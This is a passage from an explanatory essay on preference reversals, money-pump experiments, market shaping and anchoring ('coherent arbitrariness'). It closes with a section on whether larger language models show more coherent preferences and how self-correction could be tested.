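| Not yet exploited | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |
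| Everyone | 29 of 83 | 16 of 83 | 7 of 83 |

By the third pair, people who had lost money before reversed their preferences far less often than people who had not, even though those who had not lost money had already been consistent twice.

However, nobody in this experiment ever played a gamble. To stop losing money, participants only had to put a higher price on whichever gamble they said they preferred. Someone with no opinion about the gambles could follow this rule. The experiment shows that people can learn to give consistent answers within a few minutes, but those answers may not reflect what they want.

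Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that what people learn from being exploited carries over to choices that nobody exploits. This held even when the new choices were hypothetical and concerned the environment, such as gambles in which one possible outcome was seeing a grizzly bear. People stopped reversing their preferences mainly by lowering their prices for the riskier gambles, and their choices between gambles changed little.

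Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren later obtained similar effects by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples, without taking anyone's money. According to *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), real or hypothetical exploitation also tended to lower people's prices for other long-shot gambles that weren't part of any test for reversals. People therefore learned more than to match their prices to their choices. They may have learned that they overvalue long shots, or simply become more cautious about naming high prices.

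The loss in these experiments is unusually obvious because it follows within minutes of the answers that caused it. Loomes and colleagues point out that people rarely meet such a transparent money pump outside confidence tricks, and that they probably avoid those by ignoring unsolicited offers. Ignoring such offers makes an agent safer but does not make its preferences more coherent.

### Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?

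Ordinary markets give people repeated practice and feedback without an experimenter who targets their inconsistencies. Plott argued in 1996 that this helps people discover preferences they already have. On his view, a person facing an unfamiliar task makes errors at first, learns from practice, and eventually anticipates other people's rational behaviour. He thought the inconsistencies occur in the early stages, while the underlying preferences are stable throughout.

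One of his examples was an experiment in James Cox and Grether's *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996). In one version, people in groups of five named the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble. The person who named the lowest price sold it at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it. Each group held five auctions for each gamble. Among participants whose earnings depended on the outcomes, 75% of those who chose the safer gamble had priced the riskier one higher in the first auction. By the fifth, this had fallen to 28%.

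The opposite inconsistency rose from 8% to 33% among people who chose the riskier gamble. The percentages imply that 29 of 60 choices disagreed with the prices in one direction or the other at first, and 18 still did after five auctions. The systematic pattern had disappeared by then, and the remaining inconsistencies may have been due to random error.

*The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* offers some support for Plott's view. Stable preferences with random errors could explain people's answers when they saw the gambles played out, even if nobody received any money, but not when they only imagined the gambles. Seeing the results may have helped people work out what the gambles were worth to them.

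Evidence from real trading also suggests that experience helps make people's preferences more coherent. People commonly demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, and the gap is wider than standard theory can easily explain. John List reported in 2003 that this gap was smallest among the most experienced traders in a sports card market.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden suggested another possibility in the same year, which they called a shaping effect. Someone with only a vague idea of an object's value may move their own price towards the market price, even when the market price contains no information about how much they will enjoy the object.

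Shaping could remove reversals without anyone discovering a preference. Suppose five people ask $2, $3, $6, $8 and $10 for the riskier gamble. The market price is the second-lowest, $3, so most people who move towards it will lower their price. Their prices for the safer gamble are likely to change little, because its top prize is only $4 and the prices are probably close together already. A person who asked $6 for the riskier gamble and $3.60 for the safer one might end up asking $3 and $3.50. This removes the reversal, but the person has learned only what others asked. In Cox and Grether's auctions, people's prices did tend to follow earlier market prices.

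In an experiment with coffee mugs, people took part in repeated ten-person auctions. When the second-best offer set the market price, buyers offered more over time and sellers asked for less. When the ninth-best offer set the price, buyers offered less over time and sellers asked for more. If repetition only revealed how much people already valued a mug, changing the auction rule should not reverse the direction in which their offers and asking prices moved.

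Loomes and colleagues then tested market experience while controlling for shaping. The gap between buying and selling prices still shrank, but preference reversal did not decline. This is evidence against the general claim that repeated markets remove inconsistencies, though markets may still correct some of them.

They also explain why a market may fail to correct a mistake. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to someone, who bids $7 for it. If the market price is $6, they buy the mug for $1 more than it is worth to them, which gives them a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $9, they don't buy it, and if it is $4, they buy it and are pleased with the bargain. In both of these cases, the mistaken bid costs them nothing. The agent in the five-and-ten problem similarly never tests its false belief about taking the $10.

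### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

People can also give consistent prices from the start without having had definite preferences beforehand. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay for it, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

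Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of all students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The irrelevant number strongly affected how much they would pay but hardly changed how they ranked the two products.

In another experiment, people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. They had already heard a sample, so they knew what they were pricing. Some priced a short noise first and others a long one:

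| Order of questions | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Both groups sensibly asked for more money to hear a longer noise. But the people who began with the shortest noise wanted nearly $2 more than the other group for every length. Each person's first answer became the starting point for their later ones, so the final prices depended on the order of the questions, much as the final exchange rates depended on order in the currency model.

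Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for a bottle of wine and have no settled view about prices in between. If they agree to pay $25, that decision becomes a precedent, and a better wine must then be worth more than $25 to them. This would quickly turn incomplete preferences into consistent prices, but an irrelevant number could determine what those prices are.

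Neither experience nor auctions removed this influence. In one test, people set a price nine times for listening to noises, and those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents kept asking for more than those who had first considered 10 cents. When groups of six to eight people bid against one another, prices converged within each group but not between groups that had started with different numbers. Groups that had first considered 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per noise, compared with 59 cents for groups that had first considered a dollar.

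A money pump can't correct this kind of arbitrariness, because each person's prices are consistent with one another. The results also make orderly choices weaker evidence that preferences existed beforehand. People did seem to have some preferences already, but they lacked a definite exchange rate between noise and money. When they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering spoiled milk, the starting number had no detectable effect on the ranking.

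### Larger language models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that larger language models have more coherent preferences. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then tried to assign each outcome a score that would explain the model's choices. Such scores generally fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those choices formed fewer cycles. Critics have objected that a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks, and that answers can depend on the wording or order of the options. For example, a model that always picks the first option may look indifferent when researchers average its answers over both orders.

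Even if larger models are more coherent, this doesn't show that any model corrected itself, because a larger model is usually trained separately rather than being a smaller one that lost money and revised its preferences. To test self-correction, researchers would have to exploit one model's preferences, let it learn from the losses, and then offer it new choices. They would also need a copy given the same practice without the losses, like the unexploited group in the 1985 experiment. Dragonevskiy's training against a bettor comes close to this design, but it penalised inconsistent probabilities for factual statements, which do not show what a model prefers.
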